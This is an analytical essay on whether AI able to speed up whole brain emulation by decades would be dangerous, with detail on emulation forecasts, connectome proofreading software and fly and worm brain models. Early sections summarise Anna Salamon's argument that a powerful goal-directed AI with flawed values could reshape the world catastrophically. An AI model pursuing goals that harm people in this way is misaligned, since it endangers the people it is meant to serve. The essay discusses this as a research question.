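# Would AI That Could Bring Brain Emulation Forward by Decades Already Be Dangerous?

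## What brain emulation needs, and what "decades sooner" and "dangerous" mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed computer model that reproduces a particular brain's wiring and dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers have partial models of worms, fish and flies, but nobody yet has a complete one of any animal. Some neuroscientists want to understand the brain by rebuilding it, and some clinicians want to try treatments on a model before using them on patients. Emulation also interests people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some of them would like emulated human minds to exist before AGI does. Emulation looks decades away, but AGI may not be, so they hope that AI short of AGI could speed up the neuroscience.

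One objection to this hope is that an AI able to bring emulation forward by decades would need to be good at a very wide range of research, and so might be just the sort of system that the plan's supporters wanted to get ahead of. Supporters reply that many narrow tools could share the work, so no single system would have to do everything. A narrow tool is an AI system trained for one kind of task, which returns an output and pursues no goal of its own. People would decide what to do with the outputs. On this view, the project never needs an agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

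Neither "decades" nor "danger" is a fixed amount, though both sides treat them as if they were. How much AI the plan needs depends on when emulation would come anyway, and forecasts of that date differ by most of a century.

### What goes into an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The diary holds too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain, so the model would copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation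 would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

They grade models on seven features: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections change with experience), detail of the single neuron, chemical modulation, and resolution in time. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The scale helps in judging claims like the one Michael Andregg (2026) made for his company, Eon Systems, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He listed four ingredients: the fly's real wiring diagram, connection strengths taken from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and one simple equation for every neuron. The model earns a high grade for wiring, but nothing on the list lets the connections change with experience or represents hormones and other modulators.

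Brain emulation needs three kinds of work. One is recording activity in a living brain, which shows when neurons fire and in response to what. Researchers either insert electrodes or make neurons produce a protein that glows when they are active. Electrodes detect single electrical pulses but reach only several thousand cells. Glowing proteins show the activity of up to a million mouse neurons at once, but too slowly to separate the pulses. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons assumes 200 samples per second from every neuron, or 14 billion data points a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Recording a million cells about 20 times a second yields 20 million data points a second, which is 1/700 of the mouse figure and 1/860,000 of the human one.

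To map a brain's wiring, technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This correction, called proofreading, made up most of the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain in 2023. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses, or junctions, between them. Because dead tissue stays still indefinitely, the obstacles are money, labour and storage (about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, for one mouse brain). By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent single-cell recording across whole living mammal brains for the foreseeable future.

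Modelling turns both kinds of data into a running program. Each neuron becomes a set of equations with adjustable parameters that set, for example, how strongly an input affects it and how quickly it recovers after firing. A fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. Finding the right values is harder than running the program. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at a 120th of natural speed. But the group had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons points out that the model also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

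| Animal | Neurons | Largest recordings at single-cell level | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about half the neurons | complete, for about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | tens of thousands | complete, for a male and a female brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | about one million | a cubic millimetre of cortex, proofreading unfinished |
| Human | 86 billion | tiny samples, in patients | a cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons proofread |

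The worm's neuron count comes from The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026); Schons rounds it to 300. The other figures come from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. The newest map, which covers the male fly's brain and nerve cord, is the largest brain map to date, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). The number of neurons grows 500-fold from the fly to the mouse and about 1,200-fold from the mouse to the human.

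For the bottom half of that table, mapping will be far ahead of recording. Researchers will have to use data on the shape, wiring and molecules of neurons to infer how those neurons behave and change in a mouse or a person. This is called structure-to-function modelling. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unsolved, and advise learning the relation in small animals, where a team can collect structural and functional data from the same individual, before applying it to mammals. Much of the case for narrow AI rests on this step, because such tools are already good at learning to predict one dataset from another in other fields.

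### Why some people want emulation before AGI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon says that intelligence with goals rearranges the world, and that greater intelligence rearranges it more deeply. She argues that most changes on that scale would kill us, and that it looks very hard to design a powerful AI that wants to keep human arrangements in place. An emulation of a particular person would have that person's values, so we would know relatively well what it wants.

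Salamon sees emulation as a stage on the way to AGI. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, and emulation would give them more time to do it carefully. Suppose a project reaches emulation four years ahead of its nearest rival, and its computers can run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than biological ones. Its four-year lead becomes 4,000 years of working time for safety. Salamon concedes that copying emulated people could also serve a dictator, or let a clan of identical copies seize power, but she thinks the odds are "probably" better with emulation than without it.

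The idea gained supporters when many people began to expect AGI sooner. In May 2023 thirty researchers met near Oxford to ask whether a deliberate push could change whether emulation or AGI arrived first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for the strategy. AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up significantly, and speeding it up must not create other risks or ethical problems. One group proposed using narrow AI to upload a mouse without a full understanding of neuroscience. The project would film the mouse's whole life, fit an artificial neural network to the recordings, scan the connectome and check the network against the live mouse, at a total cost of about $10 million. A network fitted to behaviour alone would run into the diary problem, so the proposal would depend heavily on what the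 scan contributed.

According to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, a second workshop brought 60 experts to Berkeley in May 2024. But Schons, who took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, now says he is less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is moving. He puts more weight on emulation's use to science.

### When emulation would arrive anyway

Saying that AI brings emulation forward requires a baseline, the date emulation would arrive without further help from AI. Schons offers optimistic dates that depend on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which he thinks is possible within three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for the mouse taking ten years longer and the human 20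 to 50 years longer.

He already assumes in his dates that software will take over nearly all proofreading, so counting that part of AI's contribution as time saved would count it twice. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. Salamon wants copies of specific people that keep those people's values, so his dates are probably too early for her purpose.

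The older, often-cited forecast is Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each, emulation arrives once three things are available: enough computing power for a project with a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion, a scanner that can handle a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Scanning research starts within 30 years and typically takes a decade, while the timing of the neuroscience varies much more. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives at all, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 per cent have it before 2040. An earlier version of the paper, which used different data on computing prices, had a median of 2059.

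Sandberg asks readers to take all this "with a great deal of salt", since the inputs are his own guesses. His guess about computing power matters a great deal for AI. Computing power arrives last in 56 per cent of his scenarios, against 35 per cent for neuroscience and 8 per cent for scanning, and in that 56 per cent an AI that sped up only neuroscience would not bring the date forward. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, that Sandberg has the price of computing reach an absolute floor by about 2040. Hardware may also be a smaller obstacle than Sandberg supposed. Schons estimates that about 20,000 graphics processors could run a human brain made of the simplest model neurons, though slowly, but Sandberg had more detailed neurons in mind.

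Working neuroscientists are far more pessimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?* The median participant expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, of the mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. Schons thinks a fly or a fish, with several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, could be ready in the early 2030s, more than a decade before the survey's date for the worm. Most of the participants do not work on emulation, so they may know less about its tools but also be less invested in its success.

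### How much faster research would have to run

If emulation is *T* years away at the present pace and AI saves *S* of those years, the same work has to fit into *T* − *S* years, so research must run *T*/(*T* − *S*) times as fast. Counting from 2026 and taking "late 2040s" as 2048, the speedup needed to save 20 years differs greatly between the forecasts.

| Baseline for a human emulation | Years away | Speed needed to save 20 years | Speed needed to arrive by 2040 |
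|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons) | 22 | 11 times | 1.6 times |
| 2064 (Sandberg's median) | 38 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 2068 (Schons, plus 20 years) | 42 | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 2098 (Schons, plus 50 years) | 72 | 1.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 2125 (median neuroscientist) | 99 | 1.3 times | 7.1 times |

The later brain emulation would arrive without the AI, the weaker the AI needed to bring it forward by two decades. Someone who expects emulation in 2048 and claims that narrow tools could save 20 years is claiming that those tools could compress 22 years of work into two, which would take an extraordinary AI. A modest AI could save as much time if neuroscience would otherwise progress much more slowly.

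The trend reverses in the last column, which is the one relevant to the strategic motive. For people who want emulation before AGI, the arrival date matters more than the number of years saved. Bringing emulation forward from 2125 to 2105 would greatly benefit science, but it wouldn't serve their purpose if AGI arrives in the 2040s. If emulation has to exist by a fixed date (2040 is only an illustration), the pessimist needs the stronger AI. It is therefore a mistake to combine the small factor from a late baseline with the strategic benefit of an early arrival, because they belong to different columns.

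The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that AI starts helping immediately. If the tools take five years to appear, saving 20 years from a 42-year baseline requires a speedup of 2.2 instead of 1.9. With a 22-year baseline, only 17 years would remain, so saving 20 would be impossible. Later baselines require smaller speedups, but people who expect emulation in 2125 presumably expect the science to be harder, perhaps in ways that no present tool addresses. A 1.3-fold speedup may therefore require a more capable AI than one would expect from so small a factor.

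### Three ways for an AI to be dangerous

Salamon's worry is about what a system could do if its goals were wrong. A machine that plans, acts and out-thinks people is dangerous in this sense even while it behaves well, because a flaw in its values would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A passively safe system is too weak to cause one even if its goals are wrong. The objection to the emulation plan amounts to the claim that no passively safe system could bring emulation forward by decades. It is part of a wider argument that such systems can do nothing decisive about AI risk.

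Other systems are dangerous because of what people could do with them. A program that designs proteins has no goals, but somebody might use it to look for a toxin. Developers and public bodies respond by setting danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they say extra safeguards are required. A narrow tool can cross such a threshold while a general assistant stays below it. Some of the tools needed for emulation would predict how receptors and signalling molecules work in the brain, so they overlap with harmful biology. But software that traces neurons through photographs would be of little use for making poisons.

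An AI may also do harm by hastening AGI. Salamon names hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the inputs to emulation and observes that all of them also speed up brain-like AI. It matters which gains more, but she leaves that open. Participants in the 2023 workshop worried that finding the core of human cognition might give AI developers a shortcut, and one speaker, Lisa Thiergart, wanted technical insights kept confidential. This danger does not depend on how capable the research tools are. A laboratory that worked out by hand how the cortex learns would create it too, and a set of harmless programs could add to it by succeeding. Replacing one powerful agent with many narrow tools therefore addresses Salamon's worry about goals but does not reduce this danger.

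Much of the disagreement comes from ranking AI systems on a single scale from weak to strong. Generality is the number of different kinds of task a system can do, autonomy is how much it decides and does without people, and strength in a field is how well it performs there. A system can have much of one and little of another. PATHFINDER, Google Research's program for tracing neurons, cuts the need for human proofreading about 80-fold by Schons's account, but it can do nothing else. A language model that only answers questions is very general but has little autonomy. A laboratory robot that runs all night, picking each trial by a fixed rule, has some autonomy but very little generality. A system's research autonomy is how many of four jobs it does without people: choosing the question, designing the experiment, carrying it out, and interpreting the result.

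The factors in the table measure the pace of a whole research programme, so the objection needs a further argument about what kind of AI a given pace requires. That argument is easy to make for a factor of 11, because over 90 per cent of the calendar time must be cut. Surgery, imaging, tracing, modelling and the decisions between them must all speed up together, and it is hard to see how people could stay in control of each choice. With a factor of 1.4, only 28 per cent must be cut, and a few very strong tools with no autonomy might manage that if they work on the steps that take up most of the time.

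## Tracing neurons: software for the fly and mouse connectomes

Neuron-tracing software has a longer record than most of the narrow tools that emulation would need. It has helped people finish maps of two fly brains, and there are enough figures to estimate how much it would help map a mouse brain.

### From tissue to a wiring map

After a project images its brain slices at about ten nanometres per pixel, software aligns the images so that each membrane continues at the same position from one slice to the next. Slices can stretch, tear or go missing, and a neuron that crosses a damaged slice appears to jump sideways or stop. A segmentation program then divides the stack of images into pieces and labels them, ideally with one label per cell. Proofreaders inspect the pieces in a three-dimensional viewer.

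The program makes a split error when it breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error when it fuses parts of different neurons into one piece. Merges take more work to repair. A proofreader can fix a split by deciding that two pieces belong together, but has to find the surface along which to cut to undo a merge. An unnoticed merge also causes one neuron's synapses to be assigned to another. Developers therefore often set their programs to join pieces only on strong evidence, and accept that this leaves more splits (Huang, Katz and colleagues, *Autoproof*, 2025). Segmentation of the male fly's brain and nerve cord left roughly 90 million pieces. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) puts the number of neurons in that tissue at 166,000.

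*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) reports that proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took an estimated 33 years of human work. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of corrections at about three million, or 21 per neuron. Schons estimates 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron, which comes to between 23 and 35 working years for 140,000 neurons, consistent with the 33-year estimate.

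Mouse neurons are far larger and more branched than fly neurons, and Schons allows 40 hours or more for each. The best evidence comes from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that people made over a million corrections to trace about 1,500 of its neurons thoroughly, or some 700 per neuron. Brown and colleagues describe the same volume as holding about 200,000 proofread neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' account that correction is still going on years after the imaging.

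### How the programs follow a neuron

Older programs first looked for the boundaries between cells, then grouped the pixels that no boundary separated. *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, 2018) describes the flood-filling network, which does both at once. The network starts from a single point inside a neuron, examines a small window around it, and predicts which pixels in the window belong to the same object. The window then moves, and the network predicts again using what it has already filled in, so the filled region spreads along the neuron.

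To measure progress, the Google team and its partners at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology defined the expected run length, the average distance a program traces from a random point in a random neuron before its first mistake. On a million cubic microns of zebra finch brain, flood-filling networks were about ten times as accurate as earlier deep-learning methods. Google's method also produced the 90 million pieces of the male fly, so people still had a great deal to do after the progress of 2018.

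A flood-filling network uses the image close to its current point to decide how to extend a neuron. Where a slice is missing or the stain is faint, the nearby image contains too little evidence, and a human proofreader would zoom out and check whether the joined-up shape looks like a neuron. Google's 2025 program PATHFINDER adds a similar check. It first segments the images into fragments, then lists possible ways of assembling them into longer pieces. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already proofread, scores each assembled shape by how natural its branching, curvature and proportions are. The program discards implausible joins before a person sees them.

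Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, tested the system on all the axons (the long, thin output fibres of neurons) in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. From this they calculate that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster. The figure comes from a comparison with earlier estimates of the work, and nobody has timed proofreaders using the two methods side by side. It also extrapolates from one block of cortex to an entire brain, and other regions may be harder.

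The improvements since then have been smaller. Januszewski and Rieger trained a generator called MoGen on 1,795 verified mouse axons until human experts could not tell its artificial fragments from real ones. When artificial shapes made up a tenth of PATHFINDER's training data, errors fell by a further 4.4 per cent, mainly because the system made fewer merge errors. They estimate that this would save 157 years of one expert's work on a whole mouse brain, but checking by human experts is still the slowest step.

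### What an 84-fold gain would mean for a mouse

Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain, with a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres (500 billion cubic microns), would take 7.4 million hours. At 800 cubic microns an hour, a rate 84 times lower, it would take 625 million hours.

His wording suggests that these are hours of computing, but they are almost certainly hours of human work on PATHFINDER's output. We can check this against the 157 years that MoGen saves. If correcting 4.4 per cent of the remaining errors takes 157 person-years, correcting all of them takes about 3,570, or 7.4 million hours at 52 forty-hour weeks a year. Automated tracing at the best published rate would thus still need about 700 people working full-time for five years, compared with 60,000 without it.

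In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion. Spread over 625 million hours, that is $11–34 an hour, a believable range for trained proofreaders, so the estimate fits the slower rate. Dividing the estimate by 84 lowers it to $83–250 million.

Making proofreading 84 times cheaper would make the whole map only 7 to 16 times cheaper. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, divides the Wellcome estimate into about $300 million for imaging over five years, $800 million for alignment and segmentation over two, and the rest for proofreading. He says that proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the total, but his figures give between 86 and 95. If only the cost of proofreading changed, the total would fall from $8–22 billion to $1.2–1.4 billion, most of it for imaging,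 alignment and segmentation.

Near the start of his essay, Schons says that recent advances have opened a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Further on, he puts the first one at "the low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, assuming that software does practically all the proofreading. The $100 million price is less than the $200–300 million in the Wellcome estimate for electron microscopy alone, so it depends on cheaper microscopes as well as better tracing. If people still had to put in the 7.4 million hours, their wages would use up most or all of the $100 million.

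The price before AI is also uncertain. Schons estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. For 70 million neurons that would be $70 billion, at least three times the Wellcome figure, and an 84-fold gain would still leave a cost of more than $800 million.

### Trained networks against general language models

Several groups have also tested whether a general AI model can do the proofreading. This matters for the objection to the emulation plan, because if only broadly capable systems could do the job, even the most routine part of the program would need them.

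In 2025 Brown and colleagues tested commercial language models on tracing errors, with mixed results. They showed the models pictures of traced fragments from three angles and asked whether two fragments belonged together. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 79 per cent of the mouse examples, against 90 per cent for trained students and 67 per cent for a small image network the researchers had trained for the task. It reached that score after the researchers read its explanations and added seven corrective hints to its instructions. For instance, it had treated any large gap between fragments as proof that they were separate, although missing slices often cause such gaps. At spotting merges in mouse tissue, o4-mini scored 62 per cent, well behind both the students and the small network, at 80. Each figure for the language models rests on roughly 100 examples, so small differences mean little.

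The trained networks then improved with much more data. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They used these to train a single vision transformer, a type of neural network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. It matched human accuracy at correcting splits and recognising merges in all four species.

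In September 2026, Li and colleagues used the same collection to compare two leading commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), much smaller open models with some extra training, and specialist image networks. The commercial models saw four worked examples before each question. The table below shows the best score in each group, in per cent. Each score averages a system's accuracy on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, so a system that always gives the same answer gets 50.

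| Task | Commercial model | Open model after extra training | Specialist network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, splits | 76.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Mouse, merges | 68.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Fly, splits | 74.4 | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Fly, merges | 67.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| Human, splits (species new to the system) | not tested | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Human, merges (species new to the system) | not tested | 77.3 | 66.9 |

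The commercial models had to answer in a single word, and they might do better with room to reason or tools for rotating the fragments. Still, they trailed much smaller specialist networks by nearly 20 points on mouse splits. A few thousand labelled examples were enough to bring an open model level with those networks. General training did help when the tissue came from a species new to the systems. The specialist networks did much worse on human merges than the best open model. Li and colleagues conclude that a small network is about as good in familiar tissue and cheaper per image, and that the larger model is worth its cost in unfamiliar tissue.

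In a benchmark, the possible errors have already been picked out, but a real project has to find them. Huang and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States worked on one such project, the male fly map. They trained a network on 40,000 of their proofreaders' decisions about whether to join two pieces. Only a fifth of the joins that the segmentation program suggested were correct, so proofreaders had been spending most of their time rejecting them. If proofreaders look only at the suggestions that the network rates most likely to be correct, they check a fifth as many and still find 90 per cent of the correct joins.

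They then let the network act on its own. It went through about a million loose fragments that were too small and numerous for people to examine, and the team accepted 200,000 of its joins without checking each one. From a sample, they expected under 3 per cent to be wrong, which could still mean several thousand false joins. Doing this by hand would have taken four person-years, but nobody was going to do that, so the network added to the map without shortening the project. The share of synapses with both partners identified rose by 1.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues expect people to remain necessary in the near term. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a checker for split errors that needs no training on past decisions but still involves a person.

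Software is weakest at repairing merges. Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026), in *ContactCut*, note that it has reached human level at recognising a merge but not at correcting one. Their program is given the location of the error and chooses where to cut. In 42 per cent of the mouse cases and 43 per cent of the fly cases, it put no more than a tenth of the material on the wrong side. The best rival method did this in 36 to 38 per cent of cases. When the program instead proposed six possible cuts, the best of them was usually much closer to what the human proofreaders had done, which suggests that the next useful tool may be one that offers a person good choices.

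### Making the tissue easier to trace

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has changed the tissue so that weaker software can trace the neurons. Payne and colleagues designed 18 variants of a harmless protein that spreads throughout a cell, and packed the gene for each into a virus. When they injected the mixture into a mouse's brain, every neuron took up a few of the viruses at random and typically made three to six of the proteins. The combination serves as the neuron's barcode, and 18 proteins allow 262,143 combinations.

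After the animal's death, the researchers swelled slices of its brain to five times their size in a gel, which lets an ordinary light microscope pick out synapses. They then stained, photographed and washed the tissue seven times to read the barcodes. During segmentation, software treats a change of barcode as a border between cells, which made the distance traced without error about four times longer. It then joins fragments on either side of a gap if they carry the same barcode, since they probably belong to the same neuron. This doubled the distance, to eight times the original.

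The pilot covered ten million cubic microns of the hippocampus, about a 50,000th of a mouse brain. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the viruses, and it was measured against light-microscope images without barcodes, so it can't be multiplied by PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain. One cell in five shared its barcode with another cell in the sample. The team estimates that it produced about 100,000 different barcodes across the whole brain, which has 70 million neurons. Payne plans to increase both the tissue volume and the variety of barcodes tenfold every year, which would reach a whole mouse brain about five years after his December 2024 announcement. He expects that proofreaders will still be needed, because the software will always fail in some cases.

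If this works, chemistry can provide part of a project's tracing accuracy, and the AI can be correspondingly simpler. But copying a particular human brain with the present method would require injecting viruses throughout a living person's brain, because the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive.

### Danger and time saved

PATHFINDER takes in images of brain tissue and returns traced neurons. It has no values that could be flawed, and it doesn't decide which brain to map or what the map is for. Li and colleagues' three specialist networks lost between 19 and 26 points when they moved from mouse merges to human ones, which suggests they can do little even slightly outside their training. Salamon's worry about powerful systems with wrong goals therefore doesn't apply, and it is hard to think of a crime that neuron tracing would make easier. General models would bring their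 other abilities, good and bad, but a project that used one for proofreading would do so for convenience.

The remaining danger is that the map the software helps to make could hasten AGI. Payne lists "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" first among the benefits of a mouse connectome, ahead of treatments for brain disorders. He also hopes for gains in AI safety. It is unknown whether a wiring diagram would help AI developers much.

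The Wellcome estimate gave up to 17 years for a mouse map, including five for imaging on 20 microscopes. Perfect tracing could therefore save at most about 12 years, or about ten if alignment and segmentation still take two. A human brain is roughly a thousand times larger and would take some 3.6 million person-years to proofread at PATHFINDER's present rate. The tools would have to improve by another factor of a thousand just to reduce the work to what a mouse brain takes today. Schons extrapolates that, at current costs for microscopes and storage, the first human connectome would cost around $100 billion, more than the tens of billions he budgets for the entire first human emulation. His date in the late 2040s therefore relies on cheaper mapping as well as automatic proofreading.

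In forecasts that leave out such progress, tracing could bring the mouse stage forward by at most ten or twelve years, and only if the missing wiring map is what delays that stage. A finished map would bring emulation no closer without a way to set the neurons' parameters.

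## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model: the worm and the fly

A connectome does not supply the parameters a running model needs, because electron microscope images do not directly show how neurons behave or how synapses change with use. Structure-to-function modelling has to infer both, and researchers have tested it mostly on small animals, chiefly the worm and the fly.

### From synapse counts to a firing neuron

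One of the simplest models of a nerve cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs raise the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the charge gradually leaks away again. If the voltage reaches a threshold before that happens, the neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in the fly's central brain the same two equations:

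d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input still acting on it. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps by the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a constant, *W*. The jump is positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if inhibitory. The input then fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*), while the voltage drifts back to rest over about 20 milliseconds (*T*). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage resets to −52, and it does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds.

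The group set *W* at 0.275 millivolts. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, the equations imply that one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act at once, or fewer act repeatedly in quick succession.

*W* is a free parameter, a number that modellers adjust to fit a model's output to some measurement. With thousands of free parameters and little data, many different settings fit equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model works like the real brain. Modellers therefore try to reduce the number of free parameters or add constraints. Shiu and colleagues took every value except *W* from earlier experiments and models, and used one *W* for all 50 million synapses.

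### The worm, forty years on

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully, partly because its neural activity is hard to record. Its neurons move and deform under the microscope as it bends its body to crawl, and even the best recordings capture only about half of them.

The wiring diagram also omits some signals. Shiu and colleagues cite measurements in the worm showing that anatomical connections alone poorly predict how activity spreads from neuron to neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch, and a map of synapses cannot show where those chemicals act.

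More recording would not solve the problem by itself. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and to tell which, experimenters have to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this systematically for the worm's entire nervous system. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the fly. The effectome is a map of the effects that neurons have on one another, and the paper's method aims to estimate those effects correctly even when some common causes are unobserved.

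Some models do reproduce particular behaviours. BAAIWorm, published in 2024 by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects a detailed model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. It reproduces the zigzag path worms take towards food, but not other behaviours such as laying eggs, sleeping and learning to avoid bacteria that made them ill.

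The worm shows that a wiring diagram is not enough for a working model. Researchers have failed for forty years to emulate its 302 neurons. That is weaker evidence about whether a large, well-funded effort could emulate the 86 billion in a human brain, because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, for all species together.

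### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues tested their model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The group chose *W* so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would bring MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. The other predictions came from the wiring and from software that predicts each synapse's neurotransmitter, which determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

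They then ran experiments on the model that would take a long time in live flies. They stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons and silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn, noting when MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth. They also stimulated each of the 200 alone. In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9 by themselves, and 14 of these were also necessary for its normal response to sugar. Earlier laboratory work had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded and eight triggered MN9. The model was less good at identifying which cell types were necessary, finding three out of five.

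In a broader test, the group used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. Of all 164 predictions that the group could check, 91 per cent were right. That figure overstates the model's skill, because most cell types in the light experiment had no effect, so predicting "no effect" was usually correct. Without that experiment, 84 per cent of the predictions were right.

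Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. The results depended on the wiring. When the group randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 under the real wiring.

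But the model leaves out a great deal. Every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting an inhibitory neuron has no effect. This is probably why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. The model also treats glutamate as always inhibitory, although in flies it can also be excitatory. When the group made it excitatory instead, the false-alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. They warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong.

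The AI in this work was narrow. Programs traced the neurons and predicted the neurotransmitters, while people chose the equations, the circuit and the experiments. The work produced a guide to which cells take part in a reflex lasting about a second, which is far short of emulating a fly.

### Letting a task set the parameters

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used machine learning to estimate the parameters that a wiring diagram leaves out. They pieced together the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting visual system from several partial maps, then repeated the pattern across the field of view, which gave 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The connectome, combined with the assumption that all cells of one type behave alike, reduced the number of free parameters from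 well over a million to 734: two for each cell type (its resting voltage and how quickly it responds) and one for the strength of a synapse between each pair of connected types.

They set these parameters by training the network on a task, not by fitting them to recordings of neurons. They fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and trained the whole network to report how things in the picture were moving. A small extra network read out the answer from the neurons' activity at a single instant. It could not detect motion by itself, so the simulated fly circuit had to detect it. After training, the group compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming, and the typical prediction from the trained networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly predicted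 that the fly's two known classes of motion detector detect motion and that the cells feeding them do not.

The group then removed the constraints to see which ones mattered. With the real wiring and random parameters, the networks still got brightening and dimming right but did poorly on the direction of motion. With training but only a coarse map of which cell types connect, they predicted activity poorly. Good predictions therefore required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Even together, these did not determine a single set of parameter values, since the 50 networks the group trained settled on different values and performed the task about equally well.

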